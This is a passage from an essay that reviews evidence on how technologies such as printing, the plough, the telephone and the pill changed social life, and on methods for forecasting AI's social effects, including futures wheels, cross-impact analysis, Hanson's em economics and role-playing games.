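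Rubin suspected that these figures were still too low, because the places most eager for books in 1450 were often places where the Church was strong. He needed an instrument, which is economists' term for something that affected whether a city had a press but had no other connection with its religion, and he chose the city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's circle kept the alloys for casting type secret, so the craft spread outwards from Mainz with his assistants and partners. Using only the differences in printing that distance could predict, Rubin found that a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 by 1560 and 29 by 1600. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), the published version, gives the 1600 figure as "at minimum 29 percentage points".

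The difference between 11 points and 29 depends entirely on the assumption that distance from Mainz mattered only through printing. Rubin tested this in several ways and found, for example, that cities near Mainz had not been growing faster. But Mainz lies on the Rhine, in a busy region of trade and imperial politics, and his controls may not capture all of that. In another check, he used a different statistical method and found no clear effect for 1600. It is more plausible that printing helped the Reformation start than that printing decided where the Reformation lasted. Cologne, for example, stayed Catholic even though it was among the leading printing cities of the German-speaking lands.

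Where the reformers won, towns generally abolished the clergy's privileges and then seized or destroyed the Church's wealth. City councils often led these changes, and some of their members wanted the property.

The plough may have had an even longer influence. The economist Ester Boserup suggested that because ploughing takes more strength than hoeing, men worked the fields and women worked at home where people used ploughs. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found that the descendants of ploughing societies have less equal views about men and women today, and that fewer women among them have paid jobs, enter politics or run businesses.

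Societies that already favoured men may have been quicker to take up the plough. To address this possibility, Alesina and colleagues used soil and climate as an instrument for plough use, since ploughing is more useful on land suited to wheat or barley than on land suited to millet. They also compared children of immigrants who were born and raised in the same country, and found that those whose ancestors used the plough still had less equal beliefs about men and women. Few of these children can ever have used a plough, so their parents must have passed on something besides a way of farming. Such cultural transmission can preserve a belief long after the original reason for it has gone.

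Wheat may also have affected families in other ways. For instance, it is easy to store and tax, so it may have encouraged the rise of landlords and states whose laws favoured men. Neighbouring societies share religions and histories as well as crops, so a long list of peoples contains fewer independent cases than it has names.

### The telephone

Some famous inventions did not change how people lived together. In *America Calling* (1992), a history of the telephone in the United States up to 1940, the sociologist Claude Fischer looked closely at three Californian towns, Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael. He found that people mostly used the telephone to do more of what they already did. They rang shops, arranged visits and chatted with friends and relatives, many of whom lived nearby, and they did not give up their neighbours for distant acquaintances.

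Fischer's work is a useful corrective because he began by asking what users wanted, while most histories of an invention begin with the machine and look for its effects. But he had no comparison group like the states that changed their laws late, so he could easily have missed a slow change that reached every town at the same time. People who do more of what they already did can also end up living differently. A daughter who can ring her mother every Sunday may be more willing to take a job in another city, though neither would call that an effect of the telephone.

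### How the changes come about

A few mechanisms recur in these cases, most commonly that a technology makes something quicker, cheaper or easier to do. Washing machines reduced the time needed to wash a load of clothes, printing made books cheaper, and, if Goldin and Katz are right, the pill made it easier to delay marriage. Such changes do not determine how people use the time or money they save, as the dispute over housework shows.

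Technology can also show people other ways of living. The novelas showed viewers what a small family might look like, without making children more expensive or contraceptives easier to buy. La Ferrara and colleagues describe an exercise in which Brazilian women of modest means assembled pictures of television families and of ordinary ones. The television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary ones were poor, had more children and often looked miserable. Globo's effect was strongest in poorer and less educated households, which had fewer chances to see small families in books or among friends.

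A technology can shift bargaining power by changing people's outside options, meaning what they can have if they leave a relationship or refuse a bargain. When an unmarried American woman became pregnant in the 1950s, the couple generally married. Once other women could use the pill or have an abortion, a man who did not want to marry had more alternatives. A woman unwilling to do either was then in a weaker position to insist on a wedding, even though her own circumstances had not changed.

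Finally, an old gatekeeper may lose control. Before printing, a heretic who wanted a large audience needed a pulpit or many scribes. Until states changed their laws, a nineteen-year-old who wanted the pill needed her parents' consent or had to tell a doctor that she was engaged. But new gatekeepers often take over. Brazilians who learned about family life from television learned largely from one network, and eight families or groups controlled the country's television licences.

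### Why these cases may exaggerate

Researchers tend to study inventions they suspect had an effect, and journals prefer to publish positive results. Suppose economists test a hundred technologies, of which ten really changed family life. A good test might detect eight of those ten and wrongly find an effect in one in twenty of the other ninety, or four or five more. If journals publish only the positive results, readers will see about a dozen studies, all reporting that technology changed the family, and won't see the other 88.

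Small samples make this worse. With only 21 villages gaining cable, a modest effect would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the estimates that stand out tend to be those inflated by chance. This may partly explain why the estimated effect of cable in India was equivalent to up to five years of schooling and that of novelas in Brazil to only 1.6, although the two studies measured different things. Even a real effect may explain little of the overall change. If Globo accounts for 7% of Brazil's fall in fertility, the other 93% is due to schooling, incomes, contraception and other factors.

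Comparing states that changed their laws early with those that changed late can also understate the pill's effect, because it cancels out anything that happened to the whole country at once. If the pill led employers everywhere to take young women more seriously, women in the late states benefited as well, and the comparison would miss it. Natural experiments can detect local differences well, but they tend to miss changes across a whole society, which are often what people most want to know about.

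Kulveit points out that earlier machines left people in their roles. This is true of all these technologies, so the evidence applies most directly to AI under slow diffusion and offers no precedent for AI fully replacing people in those roles. Under compressed progress, several changes as large as those brought by the pill or the printing press might arrive within the same few years, before researchers had finished measuring the first.

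## How well have people foreseen the social effects of technology?

Researchers still disagree about how the contraceptive pill affected marriage, more than sixty years after it went on sale. People who want to prepare for AI's effects on families or courts can't wait that long for measurements, so they have to rely on forecasts. How far to trust those forecasts depends partly on how accurate earlier ones were.

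### The telephone and the suburb

Late in 1876, William Orton, president of the Western Union telegraph company, refused to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) recounts how the refusal made him famous for the worst decision in American business history. But stories like Orton's show only that some people were badly wrong. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool also looked for people who had been right, by comparing predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War with what happened.

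Alexander Graham Bell made one of the best forecasts about the telephone. In 1878, when many telephones still came in pairs joined by a private line, he told investors that wires would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them, and that other wires would link cities. Other forecasters did worse. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, thought Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. Many people expected to hear concerts and news by telephone, but radio later provided these instead. John Carty, chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, hoped that a world telephone system would unite humanity in brotherhood.

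Pool found that good forecasts tended to come from people who considered both what engineers could build and what customers would pay for. Bell's prediction of a central telephone office met both conditions. Connecting each pair of 1,000 customers directly would take 499,500 wires, while connecting them through a central office takes 1,000. Unlike most forecasters, Bell also had a company that could help make his prediction come true.

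This method is better at predicting how many people will use a technology than how it will affect them. Pool thought the telephone had encouraged skyscrapers, because managers no longer had to work beside their factories. He thought it had also encouraged suburbs, because people could live farther away and stay in touch. Someone who knew in 1880 how many telephones there would be in 1930 still couldn't have predicted whether cities would become denser or spread out. Pool's own forecasting was good. Pew Research Center (2005) recalls that he expected linked computers to form a free-wheeling, open network that regulators would question.

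In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells foresaw a social effect of faster transport, the spread of cities. He argued that a city's size depends on how far people can travel in the time they are willing to spend getting to work. With an hour's journey, a city can cover about 50 square miles if people walk at four miles an hour, but about 2,800 if they travel at thirty. Wells concluded that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to live almost anywhere in southern England, and that towns would merge into what he called urban regions. He overestimated the distance, but cities did spread for the reason he gave. His prediction relied only on the fairly stable amount of time people will spend commuting and the clear trend towards faster transport.

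Readers remember this forecast partly because it came true. In the same book, Wells wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. He also expected engineers and scientists to take over government and create a world state.

Even inventors can overlook how people will use their inventions to work together. Doug Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, wrote a 132-page report in 1962 on how computers could extend human thinking. *Predicting the future* points out that he didn't mention collaboration until page 105, where he described it as a bonus that "wasn't easily foreseen". He had noticed it by having several people work together at linked terminals.

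### Scoring old forecasts

To find out how often forecasts come true, we have to choose forecasters without regard to their success and count their failures too. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports that he asked Arb Research, a research consultancy, to score forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation based on their stories rather than the accuracy of their forecasts. Arb scored only their non-fiction, which was fair because, as SF Encyclopedia notes, science-fiction writers seldom see themselves as prophets.

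Arb searched 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's totals cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and his percentages leave out the third category. Subtracting the predictions about technology alone from his totals leaves those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

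| | All predictions right | Technology alone | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) sums up the writers' record as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky is a little more positive, mainly because Asimov got nearly half of his difficult predictions right. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on telephone screens, though he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky had a stake in the result, because his argument that AI could make this the most important century in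 history depends on long-range forecasts having some value. But he linked to the full list of predictions so that readers could check the scores.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, judged the futurists on a Wikipedia list much more harshly. He gave accuracy scores of 10% to Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, 7% to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 3% to the physicist Michio Kaku. He could not score most of the others, because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future.

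Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they looked at different people. The futurists Luu studied typically applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. He found that people with deep knowledge of a field did much better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for instance, got about half of his nine predictions about computing right. Luu's finding agrees with Pool's but is weaker evidence, because Luu chose his good forecasters from memory.

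The two also apply different standards. Luu counts a near miss as a miss. But even if all 69 predictions that Karnofsky left out counted as wrong, the three writers' combined score would fall only from 44% to 37%. Luu also refuses to score a statement that something "may well" happen, since nothing could prove it false, while Arb marked some such statements as right. In 1964 Clarke predicted that within perhaps fifty years people could conduct their business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Karnofsky counts this as correct because he reads it as a prediction about business calls. If Clarke meant that it would no longer matter where anyone worked, he was at best half right.

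Accuracy percentages from different scorers can't be compared directly, because they depend heavily on the standard each scorer uses. An admirer credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of his predictions on Wikipedia, but Luu scored the same list and got 7%. In Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a language model matched Arb's scores on only seven of ten predictions by Asimov, even after Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's.

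In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. About 45% had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as right. The pervasive use of computers in business did very well, while human hibernation was among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of such forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this as evidence of gross overconfidence.

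Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when the technologies behind computers and communications were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Many current forecasts of AI progress rely on similar trends. Wells's forecast about suburbs also relied on such a trend, but he needed to know how people would respond to faster transport as well.

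### Predicting machines and predicting their consequences

None of these exercises scores social forecasts separately. Albright's list consists of technical innovations, and Luu's percentages combine every kind of prediction. Arb labeled predictions about technology and culture, but Karnofsky's published totals don't separate them from the rest. The nearest substitute is the last column of the table, where the three writers got 35% right, compared with 51% for technology alone, and each did worse there than on technology. This fits the idea that social effects are harder to foresee, but the column also includes economic forecasts, and those predictions may have been harder in other ways.

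The scoring also tends to leave out social forecasts. Arb dropped any prediction that had no bearing on technology. Spicer's language model missed two of Asimov's predictions that Arb had included: that birth rates would fall towards replacement level, and that governments would adopt policies to reduce them. Spicer suspects the model classified both as unrelated to technology. But technology can change birth rates, as television did in Brazil.

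In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser, who has read many old predictions, gives his general impression that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will be technically possible. He thinks futurists do much better at this, though they often expect things too soon. But in his view they show little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences, or which inventions will become popular products. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The economist Robin Hanson, however, claims that social theory can forecast a good deal.

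One reader of Muehlhauser's post used airships to explain why social effects are hard to foresee. People expected airships to capture cities and sink navies, but they turned out to be too fragile and slow. To predict how people would use them, someone would have needed to know details such as the strength of the frame, not just that airships were possible. Social effects also depend on how people respond. In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler predicted that bureaucracy would end within 25 to 50 years, because computers would do the routine work and events would move too fast for orders from above. Computers did take over much of the routine work, but many employers also used them to supervise staff more closely.

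People can learn from a failed forecast only if it was precise. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation where Muehlhauser and Karnofsky worked, gives the example of a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number of farms" by 2000. Nobody can score that without deciding what "significant" means. Social forecasts can be more precise, such as one from 1987 that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. But even a precise forecast that comes true may have been easy to make, so researchers also need to compare it with a baseline, such as a simple continuation of the trend.

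### Forecasts of social and political change

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists for the probability of various political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.01, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

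Specialists had an average error of 0.034 when forecasting which countries would become declared nuclear powers, compared with 0.057 for others. They had no advantage in forecasting which borders would change, with an average error of 0.097 against 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, error also grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear powers. One likely reason is that a nuclear programme needs years of work and special equipment, which an expert can follow, while a border can move because of a sudden war or the collapse of a government.

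Both groups did better on borders than a rule that gave every case the average rate of change, even though that rule used the true rate, which nobody could have known in advance. So long-range forecasting isn't hopeless. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. There were also only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. None of the questions was about the social effects of a technology.

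The Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, published *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* in 2023. The collaborative gave teams of social scientists past data on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and asked them to predict the monthly figures for the following year. On average, the 86 teams in the first round did no better than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical average or extending a straight line. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, drew on several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. The forecasts covered the first year of the Covid pandemic, which may have made them unusually difficult.

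Behavioural researchers do better when they predict the results of experiments. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, researchers' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.61 with the effects the study found, compared with 0.38 for participants recruited at a university. In an experiment, unlike in a society, researchers can change a few things and hold the rest steady.

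The most encouraging result comes from research on moral opinion in the United States. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) starts from the theory that an opinion spreads if people can defend it with arguments that both liberals and conservatives accept, namely those about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Appeals to authority or purity move conservatives but do little for liberals, so they are less useful for persuading the whole country.

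Participants saw a question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty, and ticked the arguments they thought people would use on each side. For each widely accepted argument, Strimling and colleagues took the share who ticked it as an argument for the opinion and subtracted the share who ticked it as an argument against. The average of these differences is the opinion's "argument advantage", which can range from −1 to 1. They used it to predict change in the logit of public support, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who agree. Using logits keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100%. Each year the logit changes by about 0.24 times the argument advantage, so an opinion with 50% support and an advantage of 0.2 would reach about 62% in ten years.

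They published their predictions before the next national survey came out. They correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of the 60 opinions it covered, compared with 60% for extending past trends and 50% for guessing. On the size of the change, the method was only slightly more accurate than assuming no change, with a typical error of 5.4 percentage points instead of 5.7, and was as accurate as extending past trends. It did clearly better than both in an earlier test on changes from 2010 to 2018, but the participants in that test had probably judged the arguments after most of the change had happened.

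Problems with the survey may explain part of the weaker result. The pandemic had moved it online, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. The largest errors were on topics such as police violence and free speech for people who advocate a military takeover. Opinions on these may have shifted because of the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. Without 14 such items, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 76% of the time, though Strimling and colleagues decided to remove them only after seeing the results.

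They expect the steady effect of arguments to outweigh such events over longer periods. That could hold for opinions about AI if the technology spreads slowly, but if progress is compressed, AI might cause upheavals too often for opinion to return to its trend. An advantage of the method over extending trends is that it works on questions pollsters have never asked, such as whether parents should be allowed to leave a small child alone with a robot, although somebody has to think of the question first.

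## How can one reason about conditions no one has lived in?

AI may create social arrangements that nobody has yet thought to ask about and nobody can measure in advance. Musgrave (2016), a political scientist reviewing a book about the distant future, points out that all the evidence about how societies behave comes from the past, so theorising about the future can look like playing tennis without a net. A good method makes people's reasoning explicit enough for others to find the mistakes in it, though no method can supply the missing evidence.

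### The futures wheel

The futures wheel is a way of finding questions. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes the method, which Glenn invented as a student in 1971. A group writes an event in the middle of a sheet, asks what would follow from it, and writes the answers in a ring around it. The group then sets the event aside and asks what would follow from each answer, which gives a second ring. It can continue for as long as the results are useful.

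Suppose competent legal advice comes to cost almost nothing, but AI spreads slowly enough that human judges and legislatures are still at work. The table shows part of a wheel for this event, with each row running outwards from the centre.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants, employees and customers bring claims they would once have dropped | Courts have no more judges than before, so queues grow | Legislatures raise the fee for filing a claim |
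| Landlords and companies use the same advice to write tighter contracts | Contracts become too long to read without an AI model | Legislatures fix the terms of common contracts by law |
| Friends and relatives write contracts for loans and childcare | Those who fall out have a document to sue over | Some people take a request for a contract as an insult, while others take a refusal as a warning |
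| Law firms hire fewer trainees | Fifteen years later, there are fewer experienced lawyers to appoint as judges | More countries train judges in separate schools, as France does |

The first row leads back towards the centre, because higher fees make going to court expensive again and discourage the new claims. In a similar example from Glenn, highways attract drivers, who cause congestion, and the congestion leads to more highways. The third row ends in two opposite reactions. Glenn thinks such contradictions can be useful. A wheel made for America's National Security Agency contained both "more control" and "less control", which showed that the agency's managers could respond to the same event in different ways.

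Glenn noticed that economists using the wheel tended to think of economic consequences, so he developed a second version in which the group must consider a fixed list of areas, such as politics, culture and psychology. Without that list, a group of lawyers might never have thought of loans between relatives.

Some groups write down every effect anyone suggests and edit the list later, while others accept an effect only if everyone finds it plausible. The stricter rule excludes wild guesses, but it may also exclude the effects that are most important to find. For example, a committee in 1900 would probably have rejected the idea that cars would change courtship.

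The wheel also makes every consequence look equally likely, although likelihood falls quickly along a chain. The route to higher court fees has four steps: legal advice becomes almost free, claims multiply, queues grow, and legislatures raise fees in response. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 24% chance of happening (0.7⁴).

Yet an outcome can be likely even when each route to it is unlikely. Legislatures might also raise court fees because companies start suing over tiny debts, or because judges complain about machine-written filings. If there are five such routes, each independent and 24% likely, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.76^5, or 75%. Real routes usually share steps, which lowers that chance. If all five depend on advice becoming almost free, and only their later steps are independent, it is 61%. A forecast that court fees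 will rise can therefore be safer than a forecast of why they will.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis adds the probabilities that the wheel leaves out. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and used it in a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card described a possible event, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, the back of the card showed how much more or less likely other events had become. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) explains the later version, in which a computer replaces the die.

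Experts first list the events, usually between 10 and 40, and estimate the probability of each. They then estimate how likely each event would be if each of the others happened. These estimates constrain one another, as an example with two events shows. Let A be that most American states allow AI systems to give legal advice by 2035, and B that small claims take twice as long by then as they do now. Suppose the experts put A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, and say that B's probability would be 0.6 if A happened. Since A either happens or doesn't,

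P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

0.4 = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × P(B|not A)

P(B|not A) = 0.2

So the experts have also implied, perhaps without noticing, that long delays are three times as likely when states allow AI advice as when they don't.

They could not have put P(B|A) at 0.9. In 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 40. Even if B never happened without A, only 40 futures would have both, so P(B|A) cannot exceed 40/50, or 0.8. An expert who insists on 0.9 has to raise the estimate for B or lower the one for A. Gordon sees learning from such corrections as one of the method's main benefits.

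When there are many events, a computer simulates them. It picks an event at random, decides by a random draw whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. In the example, A raises the odds of B from 0.4/0.6 to 0.6/0.4, which multiplies them by 2.25. The computer repeats these steps until it has decided every event, then starts a new run. After many runs, it counts how often each event happened. Planners can then change one estimate and see how the other probabilities change. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, assuming more government intervention in innovation raised the probability of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 29%.

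Cross-impact analysis takes a lot of work, since forty events require 1,560 conditional estimates. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He also concedes that nobody has shown that people estimate conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones. The estimates cover only pairs of events, so they miss effects that need three events to happen together. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) expressed misgivings about how practitioners were using the method, and offered limits on the probability of several events happening together that could replace the random runs.

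A more basic problem arises when planners use the results to choose a policy. Rapid progress in AI might cause both A and B: states would allow AI advice (A) because it had become good, and courts would slow down (B) because people were already using it, whatever the law said. P(B|A) would be high, but banning AI advice would do little to shorten the queues. The computer cannot detect this, because a common cause and a direct cause can produce the same P(B|A).

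### Social science applied to one assumed technology

Another approach is to assume a single technology and work out its consequences in detail. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and cheaply run a working model of it on a computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. An em thinks and behaves as the original person would, but its owner can copy it or run it at a different speed. Hanson then applies standard results from economics and other fields to ask how ems would work, marry, vote and retire.

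He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he makes simplifying assumptions wherever he needs them to get a definite result. He assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated and that engineers can modify ems only slightly, and he describes the settled society rather than the transition to it. He expects ems to do things, such as swearing, that people do today for reasons nobody fully understands.

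His most important conclusion is that wages would fall close to subsistence. His earlier article *If Uploads Come First* (1994) explains why, using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which could start work immediately without a childhood or training. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires its wage to cover its hardware and some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and pay it back. The copies compete for the same work, so the wage falls as she agrees to more of them, and she keeps agreeing until the wage reaches her minimum.

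Even if most lawyers refused to do this, their refusal would not protect their wages. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an em costs $5,000 a year to run. A lawyer who won't work for less than $20,000 will stop making copies once wages fall to that level, but another who accepts $6,000 can continue and take nearly all the work. Hanson estimates that once ems of about a thousand different people compete for jobs, almost all wages will be at most about four times the hardware cost, or about $20,000 in this example.

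Hanson's predictions about culture depend on more assumptions. He thinks that growing wealth has made people more liberal over the past few centuries, and expects poverty to make ems conservative again. He also expects most ems to be married and religious, because productive workers today are more likely to be both. But that correlation may have causes that don't apply to ems. If married people work harder to support their children, for example, marriage might not make a childless em more productive. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% whether or not they do.

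The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objected that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He expected these copies, the ems, to be slaves, and argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience. In that case, much of what Hanson says about love, religion and politics would be irrelevant. Caplan concluded that everything depends on whom employers copy, and that no standard theory answers this. If his own answer is right, he wrote, at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong.

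Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, after which Caplan lowered his figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson went through the 23 claims Caplan had quoted. He set aside four that he thought Caplan had misread or not really judged, and found that Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Hanson calculated that without them, Caplan would have found the book only 31% wrong. These percentages show how much can depend on a single assumption, but they don't measure the book's accuracy, since there is no em society to compare it with.

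Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. He also read about the economics of slavery and found no support for Caplan's view, as he reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*. His evidence is better than Caplan's for jobs that require judgement, but it comes from workers who can quit. The dispute matters little for wages, because a free em in Hanson's world earns little more than the upkeep a slave gets. It matters more for almost everything else, since free ems and slaves would have very different families and politics.

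Another objection is that theories based on human behaviour may not fit altered minds. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, thinks even small changes could make them fail. An employer could give an em the equivalent of a stimulant with no bodily side effects, or control its sense of reward until it wanted to think only about its task. A commenter on Overcoming Bias expected economics to apply even to extraterrestrials, but not theories of friendship or marriage, because those relationships depend on brain chemistry that engineers could change. This objection is even stronger for today's AI models, which developers train rather than copy from a particular person.

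Henry Farrell, the political scientist who later helped write the paper comparing AI models with print and markets, also doubted the economics. He argued in Washington Monthly that Hanson expects competition to find the most efficient arrangements quickly, whereas real firms often resemble one another because of politics and a preference for their own kind. He thinks social scientists can identify the forces that limit which futures are possible, but cannot predict which future will happen.

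Hanson also expected ems to arrive before programmers were halfway to human-level AI. That now looks wrong, since AI models can do day-long software tasks and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages would apply to any workers that can be copied, however engineers make them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AGI. If the supply of AI labour grows much faster than the supply of factories, roads and other capital, each extra worker adds less to output, and human wages collapse.

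Even under full replacement, this result depends on how much output grows. Suppose the share of output paid to human workers falls from 60% to 3%. If total output rises tenfold, their pay halves, but if it rises fortyfold, their pay doubles. A wage forecast therefore needs an estimate of how quickly AI and robots could build more capital, and knowing that AI is easy to copy does not provide one.

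### Historical analogy

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about how fast an economy of ems would grow, because they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases used to judge a new one. Hanson uses the changes from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, each of which greatly increased the rate of growth. If the next change increases it by a similar factor, the economy will double in a week to a month, instead of about fifteen years. Caplan's reference class is fantastic claims, nearly all of which turn out to be false. Both describe the past correctly, but two earlier changes are too few to establish a pattern, and Caplan's rule would have led someone in 1700 to dismiss an accurate description of the industrial revolution.

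A better reference class contains cases that share a mechanism, not just a general resemblance. A forecaster can build one by stating the outcome of interest and what is supposed to produce it, then looking for earlier cases with the same mechanism. The search should include cases in which little happened, such as the telephone. The forecaster can then list how AI differs from these cases and ask whether any difference would reverse the result. Printing, industrialisation and slavery, for example, each suggest a different answer to the question of whether AI will weaken ordinary people's bargaining power.

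The history of printing suggests that ordinary people could gain from AI, since printing weakened the clergy's control over what they could read. AI could have a similar effect if it mainly narrows gaps in knowledge, for example by helping a tenant learn as much law as her landlord knows. The comparison works best if AI spreads slowly.

The history of industrialisation suggests that AI could bring a long period of losses before a recovery. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages later caught up, when factories still needed workers and those workers were joining unions and gaining the vote. If AI made workers unnecessary, we would have no obvious reason to expect the same recovery.

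Slavery is a closer comparison for full replacement. In his 1994 article, Hanson compares having loyal human-level AI systems to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave the owner hardly any reason to work. But someone who owned no such systems would have to compete with them. The comparison therefore suggests that power would go to the owners, and that much would depend on how many owners there were.

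The history of forced labour also shows why the mechanism behind a historical pattern matters. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes an argument that enslaving people pays only when free workers earn well above the cost of keeping them alive. By 1300, Europe was crowded and wages were low, so lords had lost interest in serfdom. In Russia, gunpowder opened the steppe to farming and labour became scarce, so the ruling class tried to tie peasants to the land. We can learn little from either case about AI systems, whose owners pay only their running costs from the start. Slaves were also human beings who suffered, resisted and sometimes won allies among the free, and the economic comparison cannot show whether any of that would apply to AI.

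### Scenarios, role-playing and expert panels

Companies and governments often prepare for uncertain conditions by writing scenarios. Planners choose the few uncertainties that matter most, combine them into several coherent futures, and describe each in enough detail to test a plan against it. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2014) reports that the first scenario planners at the oil company Shell insisted that nobody should ever attach probabilities to scenarios. Millett thinks that probabilities suit some uses and not others. A company can test whether it could survive a future without knowing how likely that future is, but it needs to know the likelihood when deciding how much to spend on preparing for it.

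Without probabilities, readers may believe a scenario because it is detailed, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month.

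A single writer also has to guess how every character will behave, whereas in a role-playing exercise different people make those decisions and try to outwit one another. Kesten Green ran a small test of role-playing as a way to predict decisions in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), using descriptions of six real conflicts. People who only read the descriptions predicted 28% of the decisions correctly, and game theorists predicted 37%. Groups who acted out the conflicts arrived at the real decision 64% of the time.

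The best-known game about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Its facilitators described 43 games, held over four years, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between the teams tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The results partly reflect the rules, since a game that rewards players for advancing their technology encourages them to race. A game played only by governments and companies also can't reveal much about families. To explore the effects of cheap legal advice, for example, a game would need people to play tenants, landlords and judges.

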